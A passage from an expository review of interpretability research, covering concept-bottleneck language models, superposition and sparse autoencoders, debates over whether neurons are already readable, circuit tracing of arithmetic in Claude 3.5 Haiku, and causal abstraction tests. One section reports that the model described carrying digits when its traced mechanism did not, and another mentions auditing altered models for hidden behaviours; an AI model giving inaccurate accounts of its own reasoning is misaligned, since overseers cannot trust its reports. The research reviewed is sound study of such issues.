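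Four measures of interpretability improved with more computation. Larger models detected the labelled concepts more accurately, kept known and discovered concepts more separate, and relied less on the residual. The tokens that a concept made more likely also matched its name better. None of these measures tests whether a person can follow a prediction, so Guide Labs goes beyond its evidence when it concludes that its models become easier to understand as they grow. One position in the text can involve 160 concepts, even with the limits on how many are active.

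Guide Labs' two accounts of the residual are hard to reconcile. According to the launch post, removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. According to the technical report, Guide Labs kept the residual because smaller models were much less capable without it. The difference in method may partly explain this, since Guide Labs trained the smaller models without the residual but removed it from the finished model only after training.

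### Four symmetries

Barbiero and colleagues' 2025 definition of interpretability required the model's translated answer to match the user's, a condition they call inference equivariance. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that this condition is necessary but not sufficient, because checking every input is infeasible, some translations change the meaning, and a user who predicts the outputs correctly may still not understand how the model works inside.

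They therefore propose four conditions, which they call symmetries because each requires something to stay the same when something else changes:

- **Inference equivariance:** the user can correctly predict the model's outputs.
- **Information invariance:** the model keeps only the information it needs for the task, which leaves fewer cases to check.
- **Concept-closure invariance:** the model's concepts mean the same as the user's, just as "black" and "noir" apply to the same objects.
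- **Structural invariance:** the model belongs to a class of models that the user can reason about.

All three versions of the two-test model satisfy the first condition for a user who knows the exactly-one rule. If the patient's record also listed shoe size, the second condition would require the model to ignore it. The model would fail the third condition if the laboratory used "positive" for a result the clinic calls negative. The fourth condition depends on the user, because someone who can reason only about weighted sums of A and B could not use any version of the model. No weighted sum of the two gives the exactly-one rule.

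### Three premises and a test for each

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) start from three premises about a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. The model and the user must share the meaning of each concept, the output must depend only on shared concepts, and the model must combine the concepts in a way the user can reason about. They accept that other users may call for other premises.

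In their sense, a model and a person share a meaning when they put things in the same order. If a person judges one apple larger than another, the model must give the larger apple a higher score for size, by any amount. Suppose a person scores three apples 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54. A model that scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.55 is numerically close but puts the first two in the wrong order, while a model that scores them 10, 20 and 30 has the order right. In a small experiment, the network with the lowest numerical error departed from the person's order most often.

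The premise does not limit how a score may change when the person sees no change in the concept. A leaking beak score would therefore satisfy the premise as long as every curved beak scored higher than every straight one.

The test for the second premise uses gradients. A value's gradient is a list showing how fast the value changes as each input changes. If the output responds to a change in the inputs that leaves every concept the same, it depends on something else. Barbiero and colleagues measure this with the formula

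violation = 1 − ‖Q_cᵀQ_f‖² / r

The columns of Q_c are perpendicular unit vectors that span the gradients of all the concepts. The r columns of Q_f do the same for the outputs. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squares of all the entries. The result is 0 if the concepts cover every direction the output responds to, and 1 if they cover none.

Suppose a model has two inputs, one concept and one output. The concept's gradient is (1, 0) and the output's gradient is (0.6, 0.8). Both gradients have length 1, so Q_c and Q_f are equal to them. Their dot product is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, and its square is 0.36. With r equal to 1, the violation is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. It is above zero because changing the second input changes the output but not the concept.

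Adding a second concept with the gradient (0, 1) would reduce the violation to 0, as would adding any concept whose gradient points in a different direction from the first concept's, whatever its name. The test therefore gets easier to pass as the number of concepts grows, and it relies on the first premise to ensure that the concepts match their names.

For the third premise, Barbiero and colleagues choose a test to suit the user. If the user can reason only about straight lines, the test compares the function's value at c with the average of its values at equal distances on either side:

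f(c) = ½[f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)]

With c = 3 and δ = 1, the function f(c) = c gives an average of (4 + 2)/2 = 3, which equals f(3), so it passes. The function f(c) = c² gives (16 + 4)/2 = 10, but f(3) is 9, so it fails. For any c and δ, the average for the square is c² + δ², which is too high by δ². Other tests allow other functions, such as those that stay constant within regions the user has chosen.

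People may be unable to use a formula that passes the averaging test. The eight-input apartment formula passes, but people who saw it predicted the model's prices worse than people who saw no formula. Barbiero and colleagues leave the choice of premises to user studies, but argue that whether a model satisfies those premises is a mathematical question.

Even when the first and third premises hold, users may also be unable to predict the model's output from their own scores. Suppose a person scores the size of three objects 1, 2 and 3, while the model scores them 1, 4 and 9 and outputs its score unchanged. Both premises hold because the order is right and the output is a linear function of the model's score. But a user who averages the outputs for the smallest and largest objects will expect 5 for the middle one, when the model outputs 4. To predict the output, the user has to read the model's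 scores.

### Shades of red and 500 concepts

Barbiero and colleagues tested the first premise on three vision-language models, which other researchers use to label concepts cheaply. The team made copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong shades of red and had the models compare the images in pairs. The models' answers often differed from one another and from the true order. Swapping the two images in a pair sometimes changed the answers from Moondream2 and Qwen2.

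Moondream2 made the most mistakes, but Barbiero and colleagues corrected them without retraining it. They sorted a set of example images by redness and matched each test image to the example with the most similar internal representation in Moondream2. This ranked the test images perfectly, so the model's image encoder contained the information about redness. The method requires someone to already know the correct order of the examples, which is easy for shades of red but would be harder for a concept such as "risk".

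They tried the second test on Steerling, counting only its known concepts and adding them in order of activation. The violation fell below 0.1 at about 500 concepts, or 1.5% of the known ones. The same test on another language model's written reasoning gave a violation above 0.8.

They conclude that Steerling's predictions depend almost entirely on those 500 concepts. But the test left out the 101,000 discovered concepts, which also contribute to the model's output. It is also unclear how 500 fits with the limit of 32 known concepts per position that Guide Labs describes. Any 500 directions would cover a good deal, so comparing these with 500 arbitrary ones would show how much of the result is due to the number of concepts.

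Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that 500 concepts are still too many for a person to inspect or combine, so they switched off all but the 16 most active. The prediction then depended on exactly 16 concepts, but the model performed worse, and they do not recommend this for practical use.

In this second experiment, with K of the 16 concepts counted, they plotted a violation of √(1 − K/16), but their formula gives 1 − K/16. Their plotted results therefore appear to be square roots of the formula's values. On the plotted scale, the worked example would score 0.8 instead of 0.64, and Steerling's 0.1 would be 0.01 by the formula.

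### Whether accuracy and interpretability can coexist

Barbiero and colleagues' boldest claim is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design. They support it with five small language models, of about four to ten million parameters, trained on simple stories. Four used 623 concepts, and the fifth was an ordinary opaque model.

They used perplexity to measure how well each model predicted text. A perplexity of 10 means a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. They also changed concepts by hand and measured how much the predictions changed.

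| Model | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque | The standard for comparison | No concepts |
| Pure bottleneck, no residual | More than ten times the opaque model's | The standard for comparison |
| Unrestricted residual | Within a small factor of the opaque model's | About a third |
| Small version of Steerling | Within a small factor of the opaque model's | The weakest of the four |
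| Isolated residual | The lowest of the four concept models | About two thirds |
| The same model with its residual switched off | Similar to the pure bottleneck's | About two thirds |

A residual seems to contradict the second premise, since it carries information from outside the concepts. Barbiero and colleagues address this with two conditions, isolation and consistency. Isolation means that the residual must not affect how the concept part learns. The concept part trains on its own errors, and the residual learns to correct the concept part's predictions without changing it. Switching off the residual should then give the same model as training without one. Consistency means that changing a concept must change the full model's logits by the same amount as it changes the concept part's logits.

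These conditions are useful, but they do not make the output depend only on concepts. In the example with the violation of 0.64, let the inputs be x₁ and x₂, and let the concept be x₁. The concept part computes 0.6x₁, and an isolated residual adds 0.8x₂. Raising the concept by 1 raises the output by 0.6 whether the residual is on or off, so the model is perfectly consistent. But the output's gradient is (0.6, 0.8), so the violation is still 0.64.

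Barbiero and colleagues write that most models with a residual break the second premise, but they list their own as satisfying it by design. The concept part does satisfy it, but the low perplexity belongs to the full model. When they switched off the residual, perplexity rose to roughly that of the pure bottleneck. The experiment therefore shows that one system can contain both an interpretable model and an accurate one, but the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy remains.

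Their own theory also implies a trade-off between how much information the concepts keep and how easy they are to follow. A model computes its concepts from the input, so they can't contain more information about the answer than the input does, and they usually contain less. A longer list of concepts would reduce the loss but give users more to follow. The trade-off could disappear for a task that a short list of concepts fully captures. The knee X-rays may come close to this, but predicting the next word of any text is very different.

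The isolated residual is still useful in practice because a user can see what the concepts alone would predict and how much the residual changes that prediction. The isolation in the experiment may have been imperfect, though. With its residual off, the model should have behaved like the pure bottleneck, but changing a concept had only about two thirds of the effect it had in the pure bottleneck.

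### Concepts that match their labels without driving the output

A model trained to match concept labels may detect the concepts accurately without relying on them for its predictions. The small model with an unrestricted residual detected concepts slightly more accurately than the pure bottleneck did, but changing those concepts had only a third as much effect on its predictions.

The same concern applies to Steerling. The launch post reports that it detects known concepts with an AUC of 96.2%, which shows that the activations match the labels but not that they influence the text. Guide Labs' technical report describes a more direct test of that influence, on a version from late in the main stage of training. The researchers added a concept's embedding to the hidden states in earlier layers and checked whether the text moved towards that concept. A language model scored the results from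 0 to 2, and the researchers averaged the scores over 72 concepts.

| Method | Presence of the concept | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Adding the concept's embedding | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Adding a concept's embedding brought out the concept slightly more strongly than describing it did, but produced much worse text. For roughly a third of the concepts, no amount of added embedding raised the concept's activation. Guide Labs attributes this to the model never having encountered added embeddings during training, and later trained it to respond to them.

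How influence is measured also matters. In the small version of Steerling, changing a concept affected predictions less than in any of the other concept models. But when Barbiero and colleagues suppressed a whole group of related concepts, the probability of the words associated with that group fell almost to zero. An average over all predictions can miss this kind of control, which may matter most to a user who wants to keep a topic out of the text.

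## The neuron that responds to cats and cars

Guide Labs chose Steerling's known concepts before it trained the model. Most neural networks are trained without predefined concepts, so anyone who wants to interpret one has to work out afterwards what each neuron learned. Much of the early research on this used InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One of its neurons responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described it in *Zoom In* (2020), and it became the best-known example of a polysemantic neuron, which is a neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

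A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is a problem for anyone trying to interpret a network one neuron at a time. When it is active, they can't tell whether the network has detected a cat or a car, and no ordinary word covers both. Many researchers concluded that neurons were the wrong units to study, but in 2026 Cammarata argued that they had reached this conclusion because of a misreading.

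### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the overlapping storage of features discussed earlier as a possible cause of vulnerability to attack. For example, a network with two neurons could store three features by using the first neuron for cats, the second for dogs, and both together for cars. Later layers could recover each feature with a small calculation, setting any negative result to zero.

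| In the image | Neuron 1 (N₁) | Neuron 2 (N₂) | Cat: N₁ − N₂ | Dog: N₂ − N₁ | Car: N₁ + N₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neuron 1 responds to both cats and cars only because the network had room to represent cars there. This sharing makes the network mistake a cat beside a dog for a car, as in the last row. If cats and dogs each appear in 1% of images, independently of each other, this happens once in 10,000 images, so representing a third feature may well be worth the occasional error. A real layer has far more neurons and therefore many combinations that barely overlap, so the interference can be much milder.

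The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one explanation for it. A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a network has only two features, cat and car, and two neurons that compute cat + car and cat − car. Both neurons respond to both features, but half their sum always equals cat and half their difference always equals car, so the features never interfere.

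### New units in place of neurons

If superposition is the right explanation, researchers have to separate the features before they can study them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, the kind of additional network that supplied the features for the clicking task. Its training penalises both errors in reproducing a layer's activations and having many of the new units active at once.

A sparse autoencoder trained on the two-neuron network might learn one unit each for cats, dogs and cars. It could reproduce the activations 1 and 1 with the car unit alone or with the cat and dog units together, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the car unit alone. It would therefore also use the car unit for a cat beside a dog, which produces the same activations as a car.

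Sparse autoencoders produced far more readable units than researchers had found among neurons. In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* used them to look for the directions that superposition predicts, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted a large number of interpretable features from a small one-layer language model. A year later, Anthropic scaled the method up to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and published the results in its Transformer Circuits Thread. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the method to the early layers of InceptionV1, where it split some polysemantic neurons into clearer parts and found curve detectors missing from the neurons researchers had catalogued.

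But the new units only approximate the original network. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when a sparse autoencoder's reproduction of one layer replaced the original, a language model usually predicted text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that nobody knew how to evaluate sparse autoencoders, but guessed that they could still be useful.

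More fundamentally, the features may not come from the network at all. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to reflect the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. That a feature looks meaningful is therefore weak evidence that the network learned it.

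Sparse autoencoders also rely on the assumption that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activations, with a larger value in that direction meaning more of the concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steered a language model towards four tasks, depending on how strongly the vector was added. Two other vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task. Naming a direction may therefore not be enough to predict its effect.

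Neurons were less tangled than many researchers had assumed. Sparse autoencoders were attractive partly because only a few of their units are active at a time, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's own neurons are just as sparse.

### A V shape

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay of October 2026 from the AI startup Goodfire, Cammarata argued that most neurons already have a readable meaning. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

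The old description and the new one both fit the images that made the neuron famous. They make different predictions about other images.

| Image | Active if it detects "cat faces or car fronts"? | Active if it detects "a V shape"? |
|---|---|---|
| Cat face | Yes | Yes |
| Car front | Yes | Yes |
| Open shirt collar | No | Yes |
| Cat face with the V covered | Yes | No |

Someone who looks hard enough can find a shared shape in most pairs of objects, so finding a V in both cats and cars does not establish the new description. Only images like the last two can show whether it fits better than the old one.

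Cammarata's case against superposition depends more on a second example from *Zoom In*. In 2019 Olah and Cammarata found that a car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. In the two-neuron network, this would be like finding that both neurons respond to cars but nothing computes N₁ + N₂ − 1. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

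Losing this example weakens the case that superposition explains why almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. It does not refute superposition in general, since Stevinson and colleagues found it in small synthetic networks. Cammarata blames flaws in InceptionV1's architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools that made the problem look worse. Researchers have since improved such architectures for other reasons, and Cammarata reports that with these changes, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons are easily interpretable at the same model size and with the same training data.

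Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars. If networks combine unrelated things when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have had many neurons that responded to odd mixtures. This is better evidence than the V because the two explanations predicted different results, but it comes from a redesigned network. Cammarata also retrained the original design, followed its least readable neurons, and found that they had spread into neighbouring categories rather than arbitrary ones.

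Evidence from AlexNet, an older image classifier, supports the opposite conclusion. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that AlexNet's neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata's account could accommodate this result if AlexNet's neurons are messy because its design is old, but then "already clean" would describe only some neural networks.

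### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata makes similar claims about language models. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started used a language model to write descriptions of neurons, and found only about 1.7% of the neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

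Neurons in the newer Qwen3-32B can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and these two "poles" of a neuron may mean different things. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

The estimate depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation, in which a developing neuron begins to detect offshoots of what it already detects. Another neuron responds to the Titanic, but its weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. An automated tool also assigned it unrelated jobs, often because the neuron activated when the next word would be "boat" and the tool examined only the preceding words. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages change with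 the threshold for weak activations and warns against relying on a single score.

### Descriptions written by AI agents

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested these ideas on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They define a neuron as a single unit in the middle of an MLP, a block in each layer of a language model. The MLP computes its neurons' activations from the hidden state, and each neuron then adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the hidden state. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture of experts, so its neurons come in groups called experts, and a component called a router picks a few experts for each token.

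Most of these activations barely affect the model's predictions. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero for every token, the model's error in predicting text rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations in the top or bottom 3% of its range.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons cause each strong activation and how later neurons use it, and grouped activations that work in the same way into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

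To describe a neuron, AI agents run experiments on it and write a short account in ordinary language. Another model, the judge, then tries to use the description:

- **Detection.** The judge predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The judge guessed the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these guesses in place of the real values recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. If that damage was an extra error of 0.010, the guesses removed 0.0073 of it.
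- **Writing new text.** Working from descriptions, a model wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of existing text.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because the passages are easy to tell apart from random text. A judge that knows only "something about Colorado" can reject nearly all random text, but would have more trouble with passages about Utah. Neurons that rarely fire are also hard to predict. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it does not. Out of a thousand passages, the judge would flag about 51, 50 of them wrongly. The third result is stronger evidence, since a description that only summarised known examples would be unlikely to produce a new record.

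The paper's comparison with random directions also matters because dead-salmon results are possible. A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of neurons, and there is no reason to expect training to have made it meaningful. If such mixtures divided into a few modes as neatly as neurons do, the neatness would be due more to the method than to the neurons. The headline figures of 95% and 73% cover only neurons, so they can't rule this out on their own.

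*Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that even the neurons most closely tied to a concept also respond to other concepts, but usually at different strengths. A moderate activation may therefore have its own meaning, which a description of only the strongest activations would miss.

### One neuron for two Johns

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have a single effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem as unrelated as cats and cars, but the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. An earlier automated description of the neuron, based on when it is active, doesn't mention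 John.

Shone and Dunlap measured neurons by what they add to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still contribute different concepts in different cases, so this result doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning.

The descriptions also have some practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and effects and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally detected it better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models.

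### Easy texts and hard ones

Some of the disagreement is about which data researchers should use. The InceptionV1 neuron would look like a plain cat detector on a data set of pets and a plain car detector on a data set of vehicles. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, LessWrong, 2026) argued that interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate surprising behaviour, so descriptions should predict what happens on unfamiliar inputs. A simple test would be whether people can predict what the model will do better from a description than from reading the prompt.

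The post suggests several harder kinds of text: patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, odd tokens that trigger strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. This demand seems reasonable, because a description that works on ordinary web pages might fail on the inputs that safety researchers care about, and the 95% figure doesn't rule that out.

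Another reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested whether the sparsity result holds for other models. It measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in error to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose.

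| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The model that Goodfire tested also looks less sparse in this analysis. Tigges and colleagues kept only 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, but they also kept all of a shared expert that is always active, which brings the total to about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, it got the same error with 12%. These corrections don't affect the claim that each neuron has one main function, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

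Others doubted that the essay changes much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier, and that Nanda found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

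"Little more than a hunch" was a fair description of parts of the essay, but it has fit less well since the companion paper appeared. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because Cammarata counts neurons whose main function someone can state, while Hilton estimates how much anyone understands of how the model works.

### Learning a concept from a neuron

Suppose experiments confirmed that the InceptionV1 neuron detects a V. Few people had ever grouped cat faces with car fronts, but anyone could learn to see the V in a minute and then predict the neuron's response to new images. The neuron would seem to have had this human-understandable meaning even before anyone thought of the grouping. Failing to interpret a neuron is therefore weak evidence that it has no simple meaning.

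But predicting when a neuron fires is too weak a standard by itself. The list "cat faces or car fronts" might predict the neuron well on most photographs, much as a lookup table is right for every case it contains. "It detects a V" is a better explanation because it also covers unlisted cases. The do-it-yourself neuron falls in between. Its history makes sense in hindsight, but someone who knew only about "iy" and "diy" would have trouble predicting the next offshoot.

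Goodfire's tests used a language model as the judge, so they show that a model can apply the descriptions. People may find them harder to use, as they did with unfamiliar named concepts such as "grey fever" in the alien experiment. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, the judge model is a stand-in for people, and experiments with people would have to validate it.

### From single neurons to the network

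Even a correct description of every neuron would leave much of the network unexplained. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for a single token. Reading one description every ten seconds would take a person 33 days without a break, so the model would be decomposable but not simulatable. If 3% of the neurons remained unexplained, in line with Cammarata's estimate for a different model, about 8,600 neurons per token would lack an explanation.

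A person may not need to read every neuron. Arora and colleagues trace which neurons have a causal effect on a particular output, and the list for one behaviour can be much shorter than the list for one token. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact the model recalls usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts.

The network also has a hidden state, which carries information from one layer to the next using far fewer numbers than there are neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the hidden state but not among the neurons, partly because the hidden state needs more compression and partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, information passes between readable neurons through a hidden state that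 mixes features together.

In the two-neuron network, "cats or cars" and "dogs or cars" fully and accurately describe when each neuron is active. But you can't tell from these descriptions whether the network can recognise a car, because that depends on whether a later unit computes N₁ + N₂ − 1. Cammarata likewise reinterpreted the dog neurons by checking how later neurons used their outputs.

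## How a language model adds two numbers

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how features combine to produce answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One of its examples is the sum 36 + 59. The model can answer 95 without writing out any working, so all the intermediate steps happen inside the network.

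### Two paths to 95

The model uses two main paths at the same time. One estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other works out the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9 activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

Together these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would lead to the right answer, so the model does not need to carry.

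| Part of the answer | Schoolbook method | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 | Endings of 6 and 9 give an ending of 5 |
| First digit | Carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | The sum is near 92 |

The model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have. It needs this table because one feature can't detect the last digit of a sum. A feature adds up a contribution from each input and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose a feature were active for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, which end in 5. The sums 6 + 8 and 7 + 9 use the same four contributions, so the feature would also be active for at least one of them, although they end in 4 and 6. Separate features for particular pairs of digits avoid this problem.

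When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, its answer was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced how the model produced 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of calculating. People can also be wrong about why they made a choice, like the shoppers who chose between identical stockings.

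The model's method is easy to understand even though schools don't teach it. To add 47 and 38 this way, a person would note that 7 plus 8 ends in 5, estimate that the total is about 84, and answer 85.

### How the researchers found the paths

To find these steps, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of the language model's neurons. As in a sparse autoencoder, only a few features are active at a time, and many have a meaning that people can name. For each prompt, a program calculates how much the active features contribute to one another and to the answer. The researchers then discard the features that matter little, group the rest by meaning and draw a diagram of how the groups affect one another.

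To find out what the addition features do, researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. With the first number on one axis and the second on the other, a feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 appears as a regular grid of dots. The plots cover every sum in the range, so these labels, unlike "cats and cars", don't depend on a few striking examples.

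The replacement model only approximates the original, so the researchers make up the difference with error terms, which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, without explaining why it moves that information.

### Changing the steps by hand

The diagram describes the replacement model, so for the original model it is only a hypothesis. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed features in Claude itself. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in many texts that aren't about arithmetic. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

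This is good evidence that the feature determines the last digit, because the researchers labelled their features before running the interventions, and the label correctly predicted the result in a very different kind of text.

The result doesn't rule out the schoolbook method, though. Both 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 carry a 1, so a model using that method would also have changed its answer to 1998. A better test would use two digits whose sum doesn't carry, such as 1 and 2. The table shows the answer each method would give for 36 + 59 if someone replaced the last-digit step.

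| Endings put in place of 6 and 9 | Schoolbook method | Two paths |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 98 | 98 |
| 1 and 2 | 83 | 93 |

Other interventions support the two paths more directly. When the Anthropic team suppressed the features for either last digit in 36 + 59, the last-digit path mostly shut down but the size estimate stayed largely intact. The model answered 98 without the 6 and 91 without the 9, so the first digit stayed 9, as in the correct answer, 95. It is unclear why the last digit became a 1 in the second case. Suppressing features on the size path did not affect the last-digit path.

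A feature's effect also depends on the rest of the problem. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 make the model more likely to answer 9. But other features detect that there is more to calculate, and the model uses the 9 to get 27.

Some of the agreement between the diagrams and the interventions is automatic, because the method holds certain layers at fixed values while it changes a feature. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers. They also estimate that their diagrams give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. How the model recognises that a journal reference calls for addition remains unexplained. The model might also carry a 1 in the part of the calculation that the replacement model misses.

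### Testing an algorithm with swaps

Lindsey and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the features they found. Researchers can also start with an algorithm and test whether a network runs it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) provides the main formal framework for such tests.

The researcher first proposes an alignment, which assigns each variable in the algorithm its own group of units in the network. It also includes a rule for translating the units' values into the variable's value. The groups can't overlap, but the alignment may ignore some units. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if it doesn't matter whether one intervenes before or after translating:

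translation of (network after a change) = algorithm after (translation of the change)

Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, or swaps. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, a swap takes the values a network computed for one input, the source, and inserts them while the network processes another, the base. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the outputs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) measures the match by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

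The two-unit network described earlier for the exactly-one rule makes a simple example. With two tests, unit 1 is on when at least one test is positive, and unit 2 is on when both are. The network says yes if unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off. Consider two algorithms that both give the right answer for every patient:

- The or-and algorithm checks whether at least one test is positive and whether both are.
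- The comparison algorithm remembers the result of test A and says yes if test B is different.

We can test them by aligning unit 1 with "at least one is positive" in the or-and algorithm and with the remembered result of test A in the comparison algorithm. The table shows four of the 16 possible swaps of unit 1.

| Base (A, B) | Source (A, B) | Unit 1 after the swap | Unit 2 | Network | Or-and | Comparison |
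|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | On | Off | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | On | Off | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | Off | Off | No | No | No |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | Off | On | No | No | Yes |

In the first row, test A is negative in the source, so the comparison algorithm compares a negative A with the base's negative B and outputs no, but the network outputs yes. Over all 16 swaps, the or-and algorithm matches the network every time and the comparison algorithm only nine times, an accuracy of 56%. Aligning the remembered result with unit 2 instead also gives nine matches. The swaps can therefore distinguish two algorithms that both match the network's outputs perfectly when nothing is swapped.

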